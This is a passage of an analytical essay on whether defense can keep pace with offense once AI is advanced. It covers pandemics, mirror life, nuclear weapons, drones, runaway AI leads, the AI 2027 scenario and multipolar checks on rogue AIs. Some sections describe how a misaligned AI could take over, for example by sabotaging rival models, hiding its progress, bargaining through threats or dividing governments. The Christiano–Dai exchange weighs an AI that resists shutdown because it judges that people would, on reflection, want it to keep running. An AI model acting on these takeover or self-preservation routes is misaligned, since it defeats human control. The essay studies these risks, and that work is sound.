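A disease like the original Covid would stop spreading at about 64 percent coverage, while one like measles would require almost 99 percent. Better technology can't make up for missing coverage. If 10 percent of transmission happens where there are no defenses, even perfect defenses everywhere else can reduce total transmission by at most a factor of ten.

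Homes are the most obvious gap. Disease modelers at Imperial College London simulated far-UVC in schools, workplaces and leisure venues but not in homes (MRC-IDE's *Blueprint final report*). For a flu-like virus with an *R*₀ of 1.5, lamps that were 80 percent effective could prevent an epidemic if they covered the riskiest 60 percent of these places. For a Covid-like virus with an *R*₀ of 2.5, even 80 percent coverage did not prevent one, though the lamps lowered the peak by up to about 60 percent.

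Indoor air quality measures help even when only some locations have them. *Modelling the public-health impact of indoor air quality interventions* finds that measures with 80 percent efficacy in a random 20 percent of locations would reduce yearly infections by 17 percent for a flu-like virus and 7 percent for a Covid-like one. Choosing the riskiest locations instead would raise the reductions to 29 and 11 percent.

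Buterin's three factors can also be multiplied together only if each measure works just as well when the others are present. Suppose each measure reaches 90 percent of people. If different people miss each one, the combined reduction is about 11-fold. If the same people miss all three, because they are poor, live in a war zone or distrust the government, the reduction falls to 6.7-fold. This overlap seems more likely, and an outbreak could continue among the people without protection.

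The individual factors may also be optimistic. Founders Pledge's *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* estimates that germicidal ultraviolet light can reduce airborne spread by 30 to 75 percent, a factor of 1.4 to 4, so Buterin's figure for better air is at the top of that range. His factor of 3 for testing requires people to learn almost immediately that they are infected and then stay away from others. Canadian care homes often wait days for virus test results, according to CTV News' *Rapid on-site testing at LTC homes could prevent 8000 ER visits*.

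Factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.2 would reduce transmission only 3.6-fold. That would still stop a virus with an *R*₀ of 2.5, but each case of a measles-like disease would infect about four people. Buterin is describing a world in which AI has greatly improved medicine and manufacturing, so present-day trials do not refute him, but they show how much depends on installation and everyday use. Someone designing a pathogen could also aim for one that spreads faster than Covid did in 2020.

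### Masks, warnings and vaccines

Respirators can protect people in places without clean air. *Estimating the costs of pandemic proofing the EU* puts a reusable respirator with spare filters at about 60 euros per person, so equipping the European Union's roughly 450 million people would cost around 27 billion euros. People can store respirators at home for years, and one that fits well protects its wearer against almost any airborne particle, including new pathogens. But people can't wear them all the time, and they won't put them on until they know there is a danger.

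Sequencing could provide early warning of an outbreak. The usual PCR test looks for genetic material its designers already know, whereas sequencing can read whatever genetic material is in a sample. A US program that began in 2021 has sequenced samples from arriving air travelers and from aircraft wastewater. Early detection is especially valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, detecting a virus when it has infected one person in 10,000 instead of one in 100 gives nearly seven doublings, or about 20 days, of extra warning.

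Vaccines take longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but Britain did not begin vaccinating the public until December. Most of the delay was for testing and manufacturing. Governments and drug companies have since set a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. But in August 2025, the US government announced that it was ending 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the kind Moderna makes.

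Even a vaccine developed in 100 days could come too late. Suppose 100 people are infected when scientists identify a virus, and infections double every three days. Without countermeasures, the virus would reach 80 million people, 1 percent of humanity, in about 59 days. If clean air and quarantine slowed the doubling time to six days, it would take about 118 days. So defenses too weak to stop an outbreak could still slow it enough for scientists to develop a vaccine, although manufacturing and delivering the doses would take longer.

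### Denying attackers the means

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. This should make attacks harder for people without access to a well-equipped laboratory. But according to Amodei, 36 of 38 companies filled a test order from MIT researchers that contained genetic material from a historic pandemic virus. No US federal law required such checks when he wrote.

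Screening by most companies isn't enough, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't screen. Even if 36 of the 38 had refused, a determined buyer might still have found the other two. Honest companies also have a reason to skip screening if it costs them money and their competitors don't screen. Amodei sees the same problem in AI. Anthropic runs a separate program that blocks answers related to biological weapons. For some models, this adds close to 5 percent to the cost of running them, which a competitor could save by not blocking such answers.

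Specialized biology tools have even fewer protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools that found only 3 percent had any safeguards. Many are free to download, and anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards.

Laws could require screening everywhere, and governments have more reason to agree on this than on most limits to AI. Amodei, who is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, thinks it has some chance here, since even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. Enforcement requires inspectors and penalties for companies that refuse, but not an AI that could overpower every government.

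### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have a left- or right-handed form, and mirror life would use the opposite forms to those in nearly all life on Earth. Nobody has created a mirror organism. In 2024, a group of prominent scientists warned against trying, and wrote in an accompanying report that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks AI much more capable than today's might shorten that time.

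The enzymes that break down biological material fit molecules of the normal form, so mirror bacteria might escape both immune defenses and the organisms that usually keep bacteria in check. In the worst case, they could spread through soil and water and crowd out other life. Scientists are quite uncertain whether this would happen.

Much of the disease arithmetic would not apply to mirror bacteria, because it is based on people catching a disease from one another, so that quarantine and clean indoor air can end an outbreak. Mirror bacteria living in the environment could keep infecting people even if no patient infected anyone else. Filters and ultraviolet light would probably still work, because neither depends on the handedness of molecules, but they would protect people only indoors and would not protect crops or wild animals.

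Buterin's biological defenses would not cover mirror life, but he expects people to find other ways to defend against it. A slow catastrophe would leave time to respond, but nobody knows how to remove a self-reproducing organism from the world's soil. Mirror life is therefore the best biological candidate for a black ball in Bostrom's urn against which there is no defense. Prevention is much more promising for now, because building a mirror bacterium would be so difficult that governments could concentrate on a small number of advanced laboratories. If AI made the work easy, they would have to watch far more people.

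### Nuclear weapons

Humanity has lived for decades with nuclear missiles it cannot defend against. In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was supposed to make these missiles obsolete by shooting them down. Two years later, his adviser Paul Nitze said such a system should be deployed only if it could survive an attack and if adding defenses cost less than adding the missiles to overcome them. The program spent about $30 billion in its first decade without producing a system that met these conditions. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that an impermeable defense proved unfeasible and offense remained dominant.

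Defending cities from nuclear weapons requires destroying nearly every warhead. If an attacker launches 1,500 warheads and the defender destroys 95 percent of them, 75 still arrive. Attackers can also add cheap decoys, and Garfinkel and Dafoe use a model to explain why increasing both missiles and interceptors tends to favor the attacker. Newer technology has not solved the problem. In 2025, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors able to stop just one or two missiles from a country like North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

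The nuclear powers have relied on deterrence instead. They hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers so that enough will survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. This makes nuclear weapons offense-dominant in the sense that a nuclear power can destroy a rival's cities, but defense-dominant in the sense that it can't conquer the rival without risking its own destruction.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no single power has come to rule the world. This is the best historical evidence that humanity can survive offense-dominance without a singleton, but it is weaker evidence that humanity could do so indefinitely. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

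The absence of nuclear war so far is also compatible with a high level of risk. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, there would still have been a 46 percent chance of avoiding one since then. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have been 93 percent. But even that lower risk would leave only a 37 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next thousand years, so deterrence might be good enough for a transition but not as a permanent arrangement.

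Deterrence also benefited from limits on who could get the bomb. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances, treaties, international inspections and the difficulty of making plutonium and highly enriched uranium all helped keep the number down. The inspectors never needed to be stronger than the governments they inspected. This supports the idea of shared enforcement for weapons that require rare materials and large facilities.

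Biological weapons lack most of these advantages. Investigators can usually tell who launched a missile but might never learn who released a pathogen. Deterrence might still discourage a state from starting a pandemic, but it would do little to stop the "apocalyptic residual".

AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a "transparent ocean", in which AI finds every hidden submarine, and they think AI might also locate mobile launchers. Effective missile defense could be just as destabilizing if only one country had it, because that country could attack without fearing retaliation. The safest improvements make a first strike less rewarding for everyone, such as better-hidden weapons and more reliable warning systems.

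### Drones

Drones have recently given attackers a large cost advantage, but defenders have begun to reduce it. Russia's long-range attack drones cost roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each, while a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. Shooting down a drone with one Patriot missile therefore costs roughly 80 to 200 times as much as the drone itself.

In 2025, Ukraine began mass-producing small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If it takes three interceptors at $3,000 each to bring down one attacker, stopping all 100 would cost $900,000, about a quarter of what the attack cost. This estimate leaves out radar and crews, and the defender has to protect many places while the attacker chooses one. Even so, this is a large change in a few years, and it fits Tabarrok's argument that forecasts go wrong when they assume defenders won't adapt. Lasers could lower the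 cost of each shot to a few dollars, though clouds and fog weaken them.

Amodei worries about a much larger version of this weapon, in which AI coordinates millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and suppress dissent at home. No one knows whether defense could keep up at that scale. But unlike pathogens, which copy themselves, drones have to be built in factories, which other countries can watch and bomb. Drone warfare is therefore likely to favor industrial strength, and the greatest danger may come from a government or AI that controls far more factories than its rivals.

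### The balance in each domain

The following judgments are rough, and they include computer intrusion for comparison.

| Kind of attack | Balance now | Likely direction | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Favors attackers where repairs are slow | Toward defenders in critical systems, after a dangerous transition | Faster installation of patches, verified software, early access to AI tools for defenders |
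| Contagious disease | Favors attackers, but few people have the skill | Toward attackers as AI spreads the skill, unless protection spreads too | Clean air and respirators almost everywhere, rapid detection, mandatory DNA screening |
| Mirror life | Nobody can make it yet | Strongly toward attackers if it becomes possible | Lasting limits on research, or a way to destroy mirror organisms in the environment |
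| Destroying cities with nuclear weapons | Strongly favors attackers, with deterrence as the main protection | Little change | Defenses that cost less than the missiles they stop |
| Conquering a nuclear-armed state | Strongly favors defenders | Uncertain | AI that finds hidden missiles, or effective missile defense in only one country |
| Drone attack | Favors attackers against expensive missiles, and is closer to even against cheap interceptors | Uncertain | Mass-produced interceptors, reliable lasers, much larger swarms |

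## Whether one AI could outgrow all its rivals

Even when the offense-defense balance favors defense, a large enough attacker can win. If defense has a 3:1 advantage, a defender can hold off an attacker with twice its resources but will probably lose to an attacker with four times its resources. In the Winter War of 1939–40, Finland lost roughly one soldier for every five the Soviet Union lost, but it still had to give up about a tenth of its territory because the Soviet Union had so many more soldiers to send.

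Economic growth could also overcome an unfavorable offense-defense balance. Missile defense has failed for decades because interceptors cost too much. But Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks robot factories might one day build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If each interceptor had an independent 80 percent chance of destroying its target, ten per warhead would almost certainly stop an attack by 1,500 warheads. Decoys would multiply the number needed, and interceptors launched in such numbers might get in one another's way, but a country with a far larger economy than its rival could afford to waste many of them.

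### From a head start to a multiple

Suppose the leading AI project is *L* months ahead of a rival, and the capability of both doubles every *T* months. The rival is now where the leader was *L* months ago. The leader's capability has doubled *L*/*T* times since then, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*).

If a successful attack takes three times the defender's resources, the leader must be about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3) ahead of a rival. That takes a lead of 9.5 months when capability doubles every six months, but only 1.6 months when it doubles every month. A decisive strategic advantage requires more, because the leader has to overpower all its rivals combined. Against five equal rivals that pooled their resources, it would need 15 times the resources of each.

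| Doubling time | Lead needed for a 3-fold advantage | For a 15-fold advantage | For a 100-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19 months | 47 months | 80 months |
| 6 months | 9.5 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| 3 months | 4.8 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 3.9 months | 6.6 months |

The formula treats capability and military resources as the same thing. An AI that becomes twice as good at research doesn't immediately have twice as many drones, and it may need years to build them. A rival might also suddenly eliminate the lead by stealing the leader's model, or the leader might extend its lead by sabotaging the rival.

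Progress could also reach a ceiling. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) imagines AI making research on better algorithms a hundred times faster, so that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every 3.65 days. It predicts perhaps five to ten halvings before progress levels off. Ten would make the leader about a thousand times more efficient in just over five weeks. A rival three months behind would begin the same burst of progress about eight weeks later and catch up five weeks after that. The leader would therefore have only about three months to use its advantage.

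Rivals may act before one AI's lead becomes decisive. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, considers what China would do if it knew that the United States would reach superintelligence three months earlier. It might accept defeat, bomb American data centers, or threaten to do so to get a deal. A front-runner that expects a decisive lead therefore has to survive until it has one.

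### What a runaway lead requires

The formula also shows that rapid growth alone doesn't widen a lead. If both sides' capabilities double every six months and the leader stays three months ahead, it is always 1.4 times as capable as its rival. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the lead to keep growing, which requires progress to accelerate as AI improves, or the leader to progress faster than its rivals.

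Whether it accelerates depends on the returns to self-improvement. Let *C* be an AI's capability, and suppose it improves at a rate proportional to *C*^*r*. The exponent *r* measures how much more quickly a better AI can improve itself:

- When *r* = 1, capability grows exponentially, and a lead of a given number of months always gives the same multiple.
- When *r* is below 1, the multiple shrinks. With *r* = 1/2, capability grows roughly as the square of the time since the project started. After 12 months, a leader with a three-month head start would be (12/9)², or 1.8 times, as capable as its rival. After 36 months, it would be only (36/33)², or 1.2 times, as capable.
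- When *r* is above 1, the multiple grows. With *r* = 2, capability would become infinite on a particular date. If that date were 12 months away for the leader and 15 for its rival, the leader would be 1.25 times as capable. Eleven months later, it would be four times as capable, and a few weeks after that, more than 30 times.

Real growth has limits, but if *r* stayed above 1 for long enough, a small lead could become overwhelming before the leader reached any of them.

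Past research suggests that further progress takes increasing resources. Developers have to multiply their computing power for each further step of improvement in how well a model predicts text. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But humanity could only train new researchers slowly, while a company whose AI could do research could run more copies whenever it got more chips or made the AI more efficient. Its supply of researchers might then grow fast enough to make up for the harder problems.

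The length of each round of improvement also matters. If a company needs three to six months to train a successor, a two-month lead is less than one generation. Building chips and power plants takes even longer. Some improvements could be much faster, such as better software around an existing model or a model that keeps learning while it works.

A leader also has to turn intelligence into power before its rivals catch up. The quickest way might be to break into their computers and delete their models, or introduce small errors that slowly ruin them. An attack with a pathogen would probably take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections or earning enough money to buy up the world's chips would take years, which is too slow for a project only a few months ahead. The balance between offense and defense in computer security may therefore determine whether a temporary lead in AI becomes permanent.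 But defenses that stopped a misaligned AI from disabling its rivals would also stop an aligned one from disabling dangerous AIs.

Even an AI that could defeat any single rival might lose to several working together. Napoleon lost his empire to a coalition of countries that had each lost battles to him. Experienced players of strategy games gang up on whoever is ahead. If the AI's rivals noticed the danger and trusted one another enough to cooperate, it would need a large lead to beat them. It could try to keep them from uniting by hiding its progress or offering some of them a share of the gains.

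A single AI can therefore outgrow everyone else only if it has either a large initial gap or strongly increasing returns, improves in rounds much shorter than its lead, and can quickly turn its abilities into control. This combination is demanding, but recent evidence on AI research makes it harder to dismiss.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The AI that kills humanity in *AI 2027* does not get its power by outgrowing its closest rival. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, begins three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By late 2027, the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that their best AI is misaligned. A committee of officials and company leaders votes six to four to keep using it, partly for fear of losing the lead.

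In 2028, the United States and China let their AIs run special economic zones where robots build factories and more robots. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. The robot economy would double in about a year even if it had to be self-sufficient. In 2029, the two countries agree to stop their arms buildup and replace both AIs with a single successor designed to benefit everyone. But the old AIs design the successor, Consensus-1, as a compromise between their own goals. Consensus-1 has no rival because the two strongest AIs have merged.

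The formula helps explain why they would prefer a merger to a war. If robot economies double every year, a three-month lead makes one only 1.2 times as large as the other. After a merger, everyone else would face their combined economy. Suppose that economy starts at the size of the human economy and doubles every year, while the human economy doubles every 20 years. The robot economy would be about seven times as large as the human economy after three years, and about 27 times as large after five.

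Buterin, who argues for dispersed defense, replies that the second-strongest AI could use the same technological progress to build protection. He accepts that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up at all. He wants AI technology to spread to prevent this, and he thinks hostility to open models and a race to beat China both make such a lead more likely. But he does not think that publishing a model justifies speeding up the most advanced AI research.

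The merger in the scenario removes the independent AI that Buterin's reply depends on. Kokotajlo, who wrote much of the scenario and the best-known response to Buterin, thinks this would usually happen. He imagines the leading companies buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors during 2028. Countries that survived the first biological attack would then still face a far larger robot army. Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier than the quick extermination he and his coauthors described.

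Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson also disagreed about how close a rival would have to be. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose, because the stronger AI might think of an attack they had missed or find a way to undermine their defenses. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead during the fastest progress and at least one of them had an aligned AI. But he expected that the extra work of aligning an AI would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson answered that building large-scale physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years, so a six-month delay seemed acceptable.

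The two seem to have had different doubling times in mind. If software improves so fast that capability doubles every month, a six-month lead gives a 64-fold advantage. If the number of factories doubles once a year, the same lead gives only a 1.4-fold advantage. Davidson's answer is convincing for a war that depends on how many robots each side can build, but much less so for hacking or persuasion, where an AI could use its superior software immediately.

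Davidson concluded that people should be wary of combining all advanced AI development in one project. If several projects remain independent, one that solves alignment might protect people from others that don't. A combined project would be easier to regulate, but it wouldn't offer that protection.

### Evidence from 2026

AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, but that does not necessarily make AI research much faster. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of a research project's time and AI makes the coding ten times faster. Researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for results, so the project would take 73 percent as long as before, a speedup of less than 1.4 times.

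Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) similarly found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the process, but humans remained involved.

The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the phrase to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. AI could help a lot with all these tasks without greatly speeding up the whole process, so the remark does not necessarily contradict the October report. The remark is also weaker evidence than the report, since it came from an executive describing his company's success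 and included no measurement.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. After studying the company from the inside for months, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

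Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR had no product to promote, and it saw far more evidence than the public did.

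Some forecasters expect progress to accelerate much further. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly double the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much to research. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

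Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), several of whom co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. This puts the company five months ahead of that scenario. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the METR report, even the member who expected the fastest progress had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

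A twofold acceleration would not by itself make a small lead decisive. If the doubling time fell from six months to three, a three-month lead would give a twofold advantage instead of a 1.4-fold one. The effect would be larger if only the leader accelerated. After six months at double speed, the leader would have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, and a rival still working at that pace would be another six months behind. Such a difference between companies is conceivable given the reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although the two companies measured acceleration differently.

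So far, followers have been able to catch up. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that in September, Google's new model scored 53 on the firm's index of general ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 41, so the company closed a 12-point gap with a single model. Amadori and colleagues quote an early investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. Google's return to the top is some evidence against this, at least for models available to customers.

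Models with publicly available weights are not far behind either. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best models by about three months on average, and the best open models, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind. A three-month lead is well short of the 9.5 months needed to overcome a 3:1 defensive advantage at a six-month doubling time. At a one-month doubling time, however, the same lead would give an eightfold advantage, which is more than enough.

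Tests of public models can also understate a company's lead because its strongest models may be unreleased. A developer that used its best AI only for its own research could pull far ahead while its public products improved at the usual speed. Outside evaluators might notice this if the company gave them access like METR's, but they could tell others only with the company's permission.

### Space

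An AI with a modest lead on Earth could greatly extend it by reaching the resources of space first. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that captured a millionth of that light would have around 2,000 times as much solar energy as reaches Earth. At the end of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 does something like this, turning trillions of tons of material from the planets into satellites around the sun.

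Distance may help defenders once several powers have settled different stars. An attacker would have to bring everything it needed across several light-years, while the defender could use the energy and materials of an entire star system. As the philosopher William MacAskill discusses in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), if settled star systems are easy enough to defend, the original division of them could last indefinitely, because nobody could take one by force. A power that was far ahead for a few decades might then claim most of the available stars and keep them long after others had caught up.

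Defenders would also have some warning. If an attacker launches a weapon from *d* light-years away at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the light from the launch arrives after *d* years and the weapon after *d*/*v* years, so the defender has *d*(1/*v* − 1) years to prepare. For a star 4.2 light-years away, the warning is about 38 years if the weapon travels at 10 percent of the speed of light, but only about 15 days at 99 percent.

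Destroying a settlement could be much easier than conquering it. One kilogram moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 100,000 tons of TNT, several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Planets follow predictable paths and cannot move out of the way. The balance between stars might therefore resemble the nuclear balance on Earth, with conquest nearly impossible but mass destruction relatively easy.

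In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that distant settlements would come to fear one another. They might develop very different bodies, cultures and values, and deterrence might not hold between them. No government could settle their disputes, because its messages and forces would take too long to arrive.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Daniel Deudney is similarly bleak about the solar system and argues against colonizing other worlds for the foreseeable future. Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it. He also worries that a power in control of the space around Earth could dominate everyone below. Settlements within the solar system would be much closer together than settlements around different stars, so defenders would have much less time to respond to an attack.

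Space also has many places to hide. The asteroid belt contains more than a million objects over a kilometer wide, and a small, dormant machine on one of them would be very hard to find. Large active factories would be easier to detect because they give off heat. Hidden weapons could support deterrence, as missile submarines do now.

The same hiding places would be a serious problem for a guardian. If a rogue AI left behind one ton of machinery that could double every year, that ton would become about a billion tons after 30 years. A guardian that destroyed almost everything its enemy owned might have to fight again a generation later unless it kept searching.

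A guardian on Earth could not directly police other stars. It would learn about a forbidden weapon 4.2 light-years away more than four years after someone built it, and forces traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 years to get there. So the guardian would have to station copies of itself at every settlement, each strong enough to defeat any local challenge without help. If one of those copies began pursuing different goals, people on Earth would find out years later and might not be able to correct it.

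The guardian could instead try to control who leaves the solar system. This would be much easier than policing the galaxy, but the controls would have to hold for as long as anyone might want to leave, perhaps for thousands of years. If the guardian missed a single launch, that ship could start an independent civilization, and only a faster ship could catch it.

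## Whether AI systems can keep one another in check

If no AI becomes dominant, there will be many powerful AIs, and some will probably be misaligned or serve people who want to do harm. Dispersed defense and shared enforcement both depend on the other AIs to stop them.

### Specialists, police and second chances

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can have the benefits of superintelligence without building a single superintelligent agent. In his proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, many AI systems each perform one kind of task with limited time and resources. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favor of a world with many AIs, explains that such services could cover almost everything because most of what people do consists of tasks. Creating a new service is also a task, so the services could even automate AI research. One system might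 design a drug, another predict its side effects, and a third look for errors in the work of both.

To collude, AI systems would have to recognize a common interest, communicate about it, and trust one another to keep quiet. Drexler argues that this is difficult for AIs with different tasks, knowledge and goals, especially if they remember little from one job to the next. Suppose a plot stays secret only if 20 AIs all keep quiet, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it. The plot then stays secret about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). If the 20 are copies of one model and all decide alike, it stays secret 90 percent of the time. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on real differences between the systems. It also has to compete with general agents, since many customers would rather hand over a whole project than manage dozens of services.

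Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, expects good AIs to take down bad ones, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. He has argued that an AI built only to disable a rogue AI would beat it if both had the same computing power, because specialists outperform generalists. This is plausible once the two are fighting, but the specialized AI has to find the rogue first, and people have to let it act. The rogue could also benefit from specializing, since it needs to be good at only one kind of attack while its pursuers prepare for several.

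The AI researcher Beren Millidge values a world of many AIs because it would let people learn from their mistakes. If the first powerful AI takes over the world, its makers have to align it correctly on the first attempt. Millidge thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or anything like it. Developers managed fairly well after several years of trial and error with earlier models. Among many AIs of similar strength, one flawed AI would do limited harm, and its makers could correct the next. Millidge compares misaligned AIs to criminals, who exist in every society but rarely destroy one. The comparison holds only if enough of the AIs are aligned and attack isn't much easier than defense. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, a few criminals could ruin a society even if almost everyone else was decent.

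### A rogue AI with 1 percent of the world

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, gives a more formal argument that a well-equipped majority would be safe. Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1 percent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, all 100 contestants are in the same position and each should expect to end up with 1 percent of the total, so humans should expect to keep 99 percent.

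Christiano calls the premise of this argument the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible" influence. For example, if the misaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way and put the money in its owners' account. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

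One critic compared this to a duel in which a cowboy plans to copy his opponent, whose strategy is to shoot first. By the time the cowboy sees the strategy, it is too late to copy it. Another reader replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, not that people wait to see what the AI does. That answers the critic's example but not his larger worry about an AI that hides, because people who don't know they are in a conflict have no reason to strike first. But Christiano points out that a large majority doesn't have to match a rogue AI's strategy if it can stop the AI from acting.

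He doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it accurate enough to reason from. He lists eleven ways it could fail, several of which would make it harder for aligned AIs to restrain misaligned ones.

An AI with 1 percent of the resources might bargain its way to 50 percent by threatening to destroy the world. Those who control the rest have no equivalent threat, because they would lose nearly everything they want if the world were destroyed. Christiano had no firm view of how serious this problem is.

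An AI that does not care whether the world survives can also use risky methods that more careful rivals avoid. Christiano worried less about this because he thought deliberate attempts to kill everyone were much more likely to do so than accidents were. He added that future technology could change that.

Aligned AIs also have to keep humans alive. A misaligned AI can release a plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on, and may suffer little itself, although its enemies could attack the chips and electricity it needs. If an AI does whatever a particular person wants, an attacker can also redirect it by changing that person's mind.

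Finally, AIs may find it easier to unite. Two AIs with precisely defined goals could agree on a weighted compromise and pursue it together, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*, whereas humans who pool their resources have to argue about how to govern the result. Even a moderate difference in efficiency would compound over time. If a coalition of AIs began with 1 percent of the world's resources and grew 30 percent a year while everyone else grew 20 percent, it would catch up with the rest of the world in about 57 years.

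People also spend much of what they have on living well now. If the AI started with 1 percent of the resources and invested all of it in gaining future influence, while humans invested a tenth of theirs, the AI would make about 9 percent of the total investment (1/(1 + 9.9)). Christiano notes that the majority could offset some of this advantage, for example by taxing savings.

### The cost of staying correctable

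Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime writer on AI alignment, objected that aligned AIs might lose because they let people correct them. Humans make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid. An AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than a misaligned AI that answers to nobody, particularly if the misaligned AI exploits those mistakes. People may also reject a subtle strategy because they can't understand it, and then their AI cannot "steal" it.

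Christiano replied that people could give their AI a general instruction to gain influence they could use later while making sure they stayed in control. They would not need to choose each move. The AI would interpret "in control" as its users would after careful reflection, because a user in the middle of a complicated conflict might not be able to tell who was in control.

Dai then asked what would happen when someone tried to switch such an AI off, since it might resist if it believed that the person would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano said that "shut down" also had to mean what people would mean by it on reflection. He expected that an AI that was well calibrated and understood people would, on average, be right when it decided not to defer to them.

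A guardian AI meant to let humanity change course faces a serious difficulty. It may be too slow to stop its rivals if it waits for human approval, but hard to correct if it acts on a mistaken idea of what people would approve of. The problem is worse in faster conflicts. People could review a multi-year plan to build factories, but they would have little time to review each step of a defense against a cyberattack that lasted minutes.

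*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano began a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would make the important decisions on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In an interview published the same month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk for the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers did not slow down.

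*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against one another. If a government tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies. The warning makes the majority's 99 percent look less secure, because a majority that can't agree on who the enemy is may not be able to use its resources against it. It does not contradict Christiano's older argument, which assumed that people could build AIs that were both capable and aligned. He had always named failure to do so as the most important way for strategy-stealing to break down.

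### A contest the first attacker wins

The alignment researcher Seth Herd fears a disaster even if AIs do exactly what their owners tell them. He expects the first very powerful AIs to be obedient, partly because obedience seems easier to train than good values and partly because the people who run AI projects like power. He doubts the first owner would use such an AI to stop everyone else from building one, since the attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war. More and more people would then control AIs that could improve themselves. Eventually, someone would order one to hide, build up its strength and take over.

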